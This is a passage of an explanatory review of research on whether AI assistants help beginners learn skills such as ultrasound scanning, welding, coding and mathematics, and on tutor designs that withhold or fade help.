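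No nurses scanned without the software, so some of this success may have come from the training. *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices in Performing Focused Assessment* includes that comparison for a quicker scan that checks injured people for internal bleeding. Thirty operators made 300 scans, and 84% of those made with AI guidance were acceptable, compared with 68% of those made without it. The gain is useful, but most scans were acceptable even without AI.

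Guidance may also require some skill to follow. In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice* users, a small study of one difficult ultrasound view of the heart, AI improved the images of experienced operators but not those of 14 novices. The researchers suspect that the novices couldn't yet handle the probe well enough to benefit. A novice told to tilt the probe slightly, for example, may tilt it too far.

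Results were also weaker outside large hospitals. Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, had six nurses, two doctors and two Aboriginal health workers in rural and remote Australia scan patients' hearts with AI-guided ultrasound. These ten workers had online lessons, a day of hands-on training and optional remote mentoring. Of their 181 patients, 72% had usable images from beside the breastbone, 55% had usable images from the tip of the heart, and only 45% had a complete scan. Wright and colleagues consider this good enough for occasional use when no specialist is available, but not for routinely having non-experts do the scans.

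All these studies measured the quality of images, not whether patients got a correct diagnosis or got one sooner. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes the same point about an earlier trial with eight nurses, whose scans were also nearly all adequate.

### Sandwiches and tourniquets

In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that watches through a headset, talks the wearer through each step and interrupts if a step seems out of order. Twelve students used it to make tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and to apply a tourniquet, a tight band that stops severe bleeding from a limb. They also did each task with written steps and, separately, with only the task's name and a short description of the goal.

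On their first try at a task, the students succeeded 70% of the time with the assistant, 29% with written steps and 20% with only the goal. The last figure is low partly because people can't work out a particular recipe from its name. The comparison with written steps is fairer because both groups had full instructions. That difference is large, but with 12 people it is very uncertain.

When students did a task unassisted after using the assistant, they succeeded 67% of the time, nearly as often as with its help. But they had already done the task once by then, which would have helped them whatever instructions they had used. The tasks were also short, with sessions averaging under five minutes, and like the macramé knots, they may have been simple enough to learn in one go.

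### Getting started and keeping going

Beginners who make no progress often give up, and an assistant might prevent this. The most detailed evidence comes from the workplace. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 agents who answered customers' questions by text chat for a company that sells business software. The company gradually introduced an AI system that suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

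With the AI, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled hardly changed. Among the Middlebury students, by contrast, the weakest gained least. New agents without the AI started at about 1.8 problems per hour and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months.

Fewer agents left their jobs after the company introduced the AI assistant, mainly because more of the newer ones stayed. This is indirect evidence that the assistant's help keeps beginners from giving up, which gives them more time to learn the work. It doesn't show that more people took up the work, because the company had already hired everyone in the study.

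*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a similar result from an experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When given data-science tasks outside their usual skills, consultants who had ChatGPT were more likely to hand in an answer. More than 60% of the consultants had never written code or knew only the basics, so many of them might not have tried such a task on their own.

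### When the call centre's AI crashed

The agents' higher output might have depended entirely on the AI's suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could check this because the system sometimes went down for minutes or hours, leaving some agents to answer customers without it.

During these outages, agents still finished chats 15 to 25% faster than before they used the AI. The gain grew with exposure, from little after one month of using the AI to much more after three. If agents had only been copying suggestions, they should have slowed to their old speed or below it.

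Experience alone doesn't seem to explain this gain. Agents who had followed the AI's suggestions closely became much faster during outages, while those who had spent the same months on the job but mostly ignored the suggestions didn't. But agents chose how closely to follow the AI, and those who followed it may have been keener to improve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that agents learn by trying a suggestion, such as recapping the problem for the customer, and seeing how the customer reacts.

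The estimates are also imprecise because outages were rare, and customers may have had different problems during them. The researchers could measure only how long the chats lasted, not whether they solved the customer's problem. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of AI in elite training, calls the outage result an exception in this research.

This may be partly because the agents kept practising, since they still wrote much of what they sent. Even when the system was working, it made no suggestion in 30 to 40% of chats, and agents used only 38% of the suggestions they received.

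### Consultants without ChatGPT

The experiment by Wiles and colleagues gave a less encouraging result. They randomly assigned nearly a thousand consultants to a short training session on solving technical problems, either with ChatGPT or with Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each consultant then had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, out of three that covered coding, statistics and prediction. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, could help with these tasks but couldn't solve them alone. In total, 487 consultants completed both tasks.

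Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 18 on prediction than those without it. The coding task was to clean up two sets of customer data with Python and find the five customers with the highest average costs. On that task, consultants without ChatGPT scored 63 points below the company's own data scientists, who worked without AI, while those with ChatGPT scored 14 points below them.

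Right afterwards, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the two groups did equally well. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes people stronger only while they wear it.

The comparison fits the results, but the test was limited. One question was about the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses, which a consultant might know without having learned anything that day. Another was about how to filter rows of data in Python. Nobody had to repeat the coding task alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much of it anyone could have done. Unlike Shen and Tamkin's programmers, the consultants with ChatGPT learned about as much as the others by this measure, and they got much further with the tasks.

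Two differences could explain why only the call-centre agents seem to have learned from the AI. The agents had months of practice with recurring problems, while the consultants had an afternoon with unfamiliar ones. An agent can also see at once why a suggested reply is better than hers, but a consultant who has never written code can't easily judge a page of Python that way. No experiment has tested these explanations against each other.

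### Practising with AI, then working by hand

In several trials, novices trained in a hands-on skill with AI or similar guidance and were then tested. In *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning*, Kumar, Baum and colleagues (2025) gave 38 junior doctors at Stanford portable ultrasound devices for two weeks. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, had devices with AI guidance. All of them could use the same online lessons, but nobody gave them feedback on their technique, and they used the devices only about five times each.

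Before and after the two weeks, the doctors scanned the same volunteer's heart from five angles. They used a different make of ultrasound device for these scans, so that the test would measure skill and not familiarity with the equipment. Kumar and colleagues imply, but don't say, that this device gave no guidance.

| Practice | Scan time before (seconds) | Scan time after (seconds) | Image quality after (points) |
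|---|---|---|---|
| With AI guidance | 239 | 152 | 15 |
| Without guidance | 264 | 266 | 11 |

The doctors without guidance were no faster after two weeks, while those who had practised with it were over a third faster and got better images. Five attempts without feedback evidently taught the unguided group little. However, only 33 of the 38 doctors took the final test. The groups may also have differed from the start, since the guided group failed to find 18 views in the first test and the unguided group missed only four.

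Results were similar for welding. Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues (2026), in *WeldAR*, built a headset into a welding helmet. Sensors tracked the torch, and the headset alerted beginners when they held it at the wrong angle or distance or moved it at the wrong speed. Twenty-four novices each practised with this guidance and with video lessons, in either order. Guided practice led to better performance both while the guidance was on and in tests without it, mainly in speed and one of the angles.

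The guidance hypothesis predicts the opposite, because novices who see feedback throughout every weld should come to depend on it. These novices may have avoided that dependence because the display was mostly unobtrusive until something was wrong. Video is also a weak comparison, since it can't show a beginner that her own torch is at the wrong angle.

AI's results are less consistent when it is compared with human teaching. In *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, 97 medical trainees practised removing simulated brain tumours. Those who practised with AI feedback scored higher on a final, more realistic operation than those who had an expert teacher or no feedback. But experts who didn't know how the trainees had practised rated the AI-trained and teacher-trained groups about the same. *Learning curve analysis of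 artificial intelligence-assisted ultrasound* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-assisted with conventional training for numbing the lower leg and found no significant difference in success rates.

It is too early to say whether such skills last. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction on learning simulated general surgical skills*, a review published in June 2026, found only four studies it could combine, each with 70 to 97 people and a short training period. Alpert, Kwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Point-of-Care Ultrasound*, found no proof that AI-assisted teaching of heart ultrasound leads to lasting skill or competent scanning without help.

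### Compared with never trying

Four of the places where Wright and colleagues worked had no sonographer. Without the AI guidance, a nurse there would probably not have scanned anyone, and the patient would have had to travel or wait. A trial that compares an assistant with a good teacher is useful to a medical school, but nurses in these places weren't choosing between AI guidance and years of specialist training.

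The same is true of many procedures at home, and it can reverse the conclusion about learning. Suppose 100 people in a town have bicycles with bad brakes. With only a manual, ten try the repair and eight learn to do it alone. With an assistant, 60 try it, but only 24 learn it because they have to think less. The share of triers who learn falls from 80% to 40%, but three times as many people can fix a brake unaided.

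An experiment that told people from this town to repair a brake, half with the manual and half with the assistant, would find only the loss, because it would not account for those who would never have opened the manual on their own. The experiments in Turkey and with the programmers used this design, which was reasonable because the students would have had their lessons anyway and programmers have to learn new libraries.

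Some people in the town also learn less. Of the ten who would have used the manual, only four now learn the repair if the assistant affects them like everyone else. The baseline has risen, but the people who were most willing to make an effort are now less likely to learn the repair.

To measure both effects, researchers would have to randomly offer the assistant to some households and not others, let people decide whether to use it, and test everyone without it a year later. None of the studies here did this. They recruited people to do a task or studied people who did it for their job, so the claim that assistants lead more people to take up new procedures remains largely untested. Uptake also depends on the procedure. Nearly everyone eats dinner and so has a reason to cook, but many people with a bad brake would take it to a shop whatever assistant they had.

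### When help is all that someone wants

One objection is that having access to help is different from having the ability. For example, a nurse who can scan a heart only while software directs her hand hasn't learned to scan hearts. On this view, results such as those of Trost and colleagues show that the software is good but aren't evidence of what people can learn.

This is correct as a point about words, but it also matters in practice, because people who depend on help may not know when to distrust it. After their tasks, Wiles and colleagues' consultants estimated how likely ChatGPT was to solve various problems. For the problems it couldn't solve, those who had just used it gave estimates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the others did. In the nurses' trial, cardiologists looked at every scan and would have noticed a useless one, whereas usually nobody checks a brake that someone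 has repaired at home.

But some people don't need to be able to do a procedure without help. Someone who descales her boiler every other year will probably have forgotten much of the process by the next time, even if she learned it well, so good help on the day is more useful to her than a lesson.

In an emergency, too, the priority is to perform the procedure well at the time. Emergency call handlers already talk callers through chest compressions, and the callers don't need to be able to repeat them a month later. An assistant might also talk someone through applying a tourniquet, if it responds quickly enough.

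For some disabled people, the help may be meant to be permanent. Hwang and colleagues mention earlier work on voice assistants that help people with cognitive disabilities look after themselves at home. A man with a brain injury may know how to butter bread and heat soup but lose track of which comes next. If spoken prompts let him make lunch without a carer, testing him with the prompts switched off would not show how useful they are, because without them he would have someone else make lunch rather than learn the recipe by heart. A better test is how often he makes lunch safely over several months, including the days when the assistant goes wrong.

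Disabled people may also want to learn skills for themselves. *CANINE* (2026) describes an AI coach that teaches people with impaired vision to walk with a robot guide dog, a physical skill they have to perform themselves. It gives feedback after each attempt. Ten people who had trained with it then had a session with a human expert, and seven preferred the human, who could adjust their posture and answer questions while they were moving. Only five people returned for a retest two weeks later, and they retained some parts of the skill better than others.

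## Can one assistant both get the task done and teach it?

An assistant can help a learner finish the job but leave her the parts she will have to do alone next time. Suppose the brake lever on her bicycle comes almost to the handlebar before the brake starts to grip. The usual fix is to turn the barrel adjuster, a small ridged cylinder where the cable enters the lever or the brake. Unscrewing it tightens the cable and moves the pads closer to the rim.

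An assistant built only for speed would tell her to turn the adjuster two turns anticlockwise. The table shows five other ways to present that step.

| Design | What the assistant might say | What the learner gets to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fading | First repair: "Turn the barrel adjuster two turns anticlockwise." Third repair: "Take up the slack in the cable." Fifth repair: nothing, unless she asks. | Recall a little more each time |
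| Giving the reason | "Turn the barrel adjuster two turns anticlockwise. That tightens the cable, so the pads start closer to the rim." | Connect the action to its effect |
| Attempt first | "The lever travels too far. What would you adjust? Try it and I'll check." | Choose the action herself |
| Hints before the answer | "The pads need to start closer to the rim." Then: "What controls how tight the cable is?" Then the full instruction. | Work out as much as she can |
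| Question during the task | "Turn the barrel adjuster two turns anticlockwise. What would happen if you kept going?" | Predict that the pads would rub |

Fading, hints and attempting the step first give her practice in deciding what to do. The reason and the question should help most when the task changes. For example, if the adjuster is already fully unscrewed, she has to loosen the bolt that clamps the cable, pull the cable tighter and retighten the bolt. She is more likely to think of this if she knows the aim was to tighten the cable.

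Fading is hard to time. If the assistant withdraws help too early, she gets stuck, and if it waits too long, she spends her fifth repair listening to things she knows. The assistant also has to judge whether she succeeded because she remembered the step or because she had just heard it. None of the trials described here isolated the effect of fading in an AI assistant. Van Nimwegen and van Oostendorp found that people did worst when they lost a program's guidance between one task and the next. That is a reason to withdraw help gradually, but they didn't test gradual withdrawal.

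### Questions while making coffee

Zhang, Yan and Suzuki (2025), in *From Following to Understanding*, tested adding questions to task instructions. Sixteen people recruited at a university made pour-over coffee and built a small electronic circuit, both for the first time, following steps displayed in an Apple Vision Pro headset. Each person did one task with plain steps and the other with short, optional questions under about half of the steps.

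The researchers had first tried many kinds of question on nine other people. They liked being asked whether a step was necessary, how it affected the result, and what would change in a different situation, such as using light-roast beans instead of dark. They disliked being told to pause and reflect, which one person called "a bit bossy", and mostly ignored questions that asked them to assess themselves.

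After both tasks, everyone took a multiple-choice quiz on each, covering facts, concepts and how to apply them elsewhere. The researchers left out any quiz item whose answer a person had already known. People scored 0.66 SD higher on the task they had done with questions. They could also tap on parts of an instruction to see an explanation, and they did this about two thirds more often when the step came with a question.

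Without the questions, people sometimes followed the steps closely but missed how they fit together. Several waited for the water to boil before starting the next step, though they didn't need to. One zeroed the scale as instructed without realising he would use it to measure the water.

Zhang and colleagues didn't time the tasks because they had asked participants to think aloud, which slows people down. A few participants said the questions slowed them slightly but were worth it. More people succeeded at the task with questions than without, but the study had only 16 participants, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

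People who were given questions didn't feel they had learned more. On the circuit task, they rated their understanding at 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for those who weren't. The questions may have made them notice what they didn't know.

The study is small, and participants took the quiz straight after the tasks. Nobody made the coffee again without the headset, so the result applies to understanding, not unaided performance. It is also unclear whether people learned from thinking about the questions or from the extra explanations they looked up.

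### Explaining why the obvious choice is wrong

Some explanations teach more than others. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. The 628 participants had to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation listed reasons pilates would suit her. A contrastive explanation gave reasons pilates would suit her better than resistance training, which the participant was expected to pick based on a model of ordinary people's choices.

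For the brake, a contrastive explanation might be, "Tighten the cable rather than buying new pads, because these still have plenty of rubber." This corrects a mistake a beginner is likely to make.

Everyone chose exercises for five characters on their own, then for 14 with or without AI, and then for five more on their own. The table gives the average share of correct choices in the last round, adjusted for how people did in the first.

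| Practice | Correct choices without AI afterwards |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| AI with ordinary explanations | 39% |
| AI with contrastive explanations | 47% |
| Own choice first, then a contrastive explanation | 43% |

People learned reliably more from the contrastive explanations than from the ordinary ones, and performed about as well while using the AI. Making people choose first had no clear advantage. Their 43% isn't reliably different from either the 39% or the 47%, and they felt less competent and less in control. An assistant that can predict a beginner's mistake may not need to make her choose before it explains the mistake.

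Choosing an exercise is a single decision, not a sequence of steps, and the test again came straight afterwards. When the AI recommended the wrong exercise, people given contrastive explanations still followed it 58% of the time, as often as people given ordinary ones.

### Telling people how they have used the help

Another approach is to leave the full answer available but try to get people to ask for it less often. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Sebastian Maier and colleagues report an experiment from August 2026 with 704 adults in the UK, who practised ten fraction problems and then solved six new ones unaided. Four of the five groups practised with an AI assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only on request. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem.

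One group also got a short message after each problem about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and something to watch for in the next problem. The message didn't tell them to use less help. Another group got points for effort. They earned ten points for a correct answer if they had used no help or only guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the whole answer. The points had no cash value. A further group got both the messages and the points.

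| Group | Practice problems solved | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test problems solved unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 68% | none | 65% |
| AI only | 77% | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 79% | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 74% | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 78% | 10% | 64% |

The researchers report the effects as *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so someone who solves 60% of problems has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another, so a ratio of 1 means the two are the same. Feedback multiplied the odds of asking for a full answer by 0.47 and the odds of solving a test problem by 1.51. The points had no reliable effect on either.

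Averaged over the groups with and without feedback, requests for full answers fell from roughly 17% of problems to 12%, and test scores rose by five or six percentage points from about 60%. The fall in requests is smaller than the 53% that an odds ratio of 0.47 might seem to imply. The odds ratios suggest larger effects mainly because the model estimates how much the odds change for a given person. When people differ as much as these participants did, that change is larger than the change in the group averages.

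The evidence for better test scores is also fairly weak. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 1.51 runs from 0.98 to 2.33, which just includes 1, meaning no effect. The result counts as statistically significant because the researchers had predicted that feedback would help and tested only for an improvement.

Feedback seems to have worked by making people less likely to ask for full answers on consecutive problems. About 39% of people with AI alone and 38% of those who got feedback asked for at least one full answer. But after asking for one, people without feedback asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. The points made people use the assistant less overall, but when they used it, they still mostly wanted the full answer. They may have avoided useful hints as well as answers.

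People with feedback solved more practice problems than people without AI and did about as well on the test (67% versus 65%), much like the students with the guarded tutor in Turkey. The AI-only group didn't do reliably worse than the group without AI either, so there may have been little harm for feedback to prevent.

Maier and colleagues suggest that the assistant did little harm because people had to ask for the full answer. That is plausible, since 61% of the people in a similar experiment by Liu and colleagues said they used AI mainly to get answers. But all the AI groups in Maier's experiment had to ask, so it didn't test whether having to ask made the difference.

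### Tutors that hold back the answer

Many AI tutors give hints and questions but no answers. Some of the largest learning gains come from tutors that researchers built for a particular lesson. Greg Kestin and colleagues had Harvard students take one physics lesson in a well-designed class and another with an AI tutor made for the course. Students learned roughly twice as much with the AI tutor, as measured by a test immediately after the lesson. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that this result doesn't show how well the students would have done later without the tutor. The study also compared the tutor with a class rather than with a tutor that gives answers, so it doesn't show that withholding answers caused the gain.

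In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google DeepMind and the education company Eedi tested a tutor in five British secondary schools. When a student's wrong answer revealed a misconception, a chat opened automatically. Either a human tutor wrote the messages, or Google's LearnLM model drafted questions to help the student find the mistake and a human tutor checked each message before sending it. Students did at least as well with the AI's messages, but they didn't have to seek help, and a person supervised everything the AI wrote.

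Ordinary use in schools has produced smaller gains. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the learning site Khan Academy, for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They randomly chose which grades in each school would use it in daily sessions for students who were behind in mathematics. Khanmigo asked guiding questions and didn't give answers. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with other practice software.

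On the district's regular mathematics test, students with Khanmigo gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (SD) over a school year. For students who took part for the whole second year, the estimated gain was 0.14 SD. Earlier research on Khan Academy suggests that the same amount of practice would have produced about the same gain without the AI.

The students hardly used the tutor. In the second year, 96% tried it at least once, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercises where she made a mistake. Of the messages students sent, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial therefore shows what happens when schools provide such a tutor, but little about what students would learn if they used it fully.

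Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reports similar trouble in another trial. Students in an after-school programme averaged about two minutes a week on an AI tutoring platform when they worked alone, and three minutes when they also had a human tutor.

The chess players had the opposite problem. They increasingly pressed a button that revealed the best move. A tutor that only asks questions doesn't give people the answer, so they may ignore it. One remedy is to make the help appear by itself, as the chess program's alerts did at critical positions. Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo in 2026 to start automatically during practice. In a companion experiment, Oreopoulos and colleagues required some students to use an AI tutor after a mistake. AI help made students more likely to get the next question right, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

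Teachers may be able to design tutors that fit their courses better. Li, Bray and colleagues report a gain in learning from AI that instructors had designed (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, 2026).

### Study modes in ordinary assistants

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have added teaching modes to their general assistants. ChatGPT's study mode gives learners guiding questions and hints before a full answer, according to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025). Gemini's Guided Learning explains ideas gradually and checks understanding with short questions. Claude's learning mode also relies on guiding questions.

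OpenAI tested study mode on more than 300 college students preparing for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students who used Google Search and YouTube. In neuroscience, the difference could have been due to chance, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether study mode teaches more than ChatGPT's usual answers do.

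The gain of 0.26 SD in school mathematics in Sierra Leone came from a trial of Gemini's Guided Learning. According to Contractor and Reyes, the trial covered 48 classrooms over eight weeks. It compared Guided Learning with ordinary lessons, so it has the same limitation as OpenAI's trial.

The evidence on Claude's mode is thinner. *TeachLM* (2025) describes dozens of informal test conversations with the 2025 versions of all three modes. The testers found that the modes often gave away answers, missed what the learner was working on, and asked multiple-choice questions where open ones would have been better. The testers were developing their own teaching model. All three companies have since released much stronger models, so these faults may be less common now.

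Richardson and colleagues write that, apart from the experiment in Turkey, no sufficiently large randomised trial has compared an assistant that leaves the work to the learner with one that does it for them, and then tested people without help. Such a trial would settle whether study modes protect learning.

### What holding back costs

The most obvious drawback is that the task takes longer. If the assistant asks a question at each step of a ten-step repair, and each question takes 20 seconds to consider, the repair takes more than three minutes longer. That delay matters little to someone learning to look after her bicycle, but it would annoy someone who has to leave for work.

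Hints can also leave beginners stuck. A hint about cable tension doesn't help someone who doesn't know that the brake has a cable. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system. Some Khanmigo users answered its questions with "idk" or asked for the answer. One wanted the answer because they had already got the problem wrong and saw no point in doing it again.

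People may give up on the tutor. Richardson and colleagues describe a small study that compared a chatbot that answered people's questions with one that taught by asking them questions. The people who got answers did better on a test immediately afterwards, because most people in the other group stopped engaging with their chatbot.

Users can also switch to an assistant or mode that does the task for them. A student whose tutor won't solve an equation can paste it into another assistant, and a cook can leave study mode with a tap. Research cited by Maier and colleagues found that students got around restrictions when an unrestricted assistant was available. A teacher can prevent this in class, but at home a strict tutor may mainly teach people who already want to learn.

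Giving full answers on request avoids some of these drawbacks. The learner can try the step, ask for a hint or get the full instruction, so she has no reason to go elsewhere. Maier and colleagues also suggest offering buttons such as "Check my attempt" and "Explain this step", so that useful help is as easy to get as the answer. People will still sometimes ask for the answer when they would have learned more by trying, as the chess players did.

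### When to just give the steps

Often the user only wants the job done, and Maier and colleagues give drafting an email, filling in a tax return and sorting data as examples. Most people in the coffee study thought understanding was worthwhile for important or frequent tasks, but several wanted to skip it when a task was trivial, temporary or urgent. Plain steps are also best for one-off jobs such as assembling a wardrobe, for emergencies, and for people who rely on prompts because of a disability.

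The task doesn't always show which kind of help someone wants. A person adjusting a bicycle brake may be late for work or may want to learn bicycle repair. The simplest solution is for the assistant to ask at the start and let the person switch halfway through. An assistant that keeps a record of past tasks could also offer to let someone try their fourth brake adjustment from memory.

An assistant can also give the user some details of a task and leave others for her to work out. It might give her the torque for a bolt, since she could always look that up, but let her figure out which way to turn the adjuster, since a wrong turn is easy to see and undo.

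When a mistake could be dangerous, an assistant has reason both to give the instruction in full and to explain it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of holding the rope for a rock climber, where the hand positions look arbitrary to someone who doesn't know what they prevent. If a beginner is repairing a bicycle brake, the assistant could let her experiment with the cable while the bicycle is on a stand. Before she rides away, it should tell her to squeeze the lever hard, check that the pads hit the rim and not the tyre, and make sure the cable doesn't slip, even if she has done the rest of the repair from memory.
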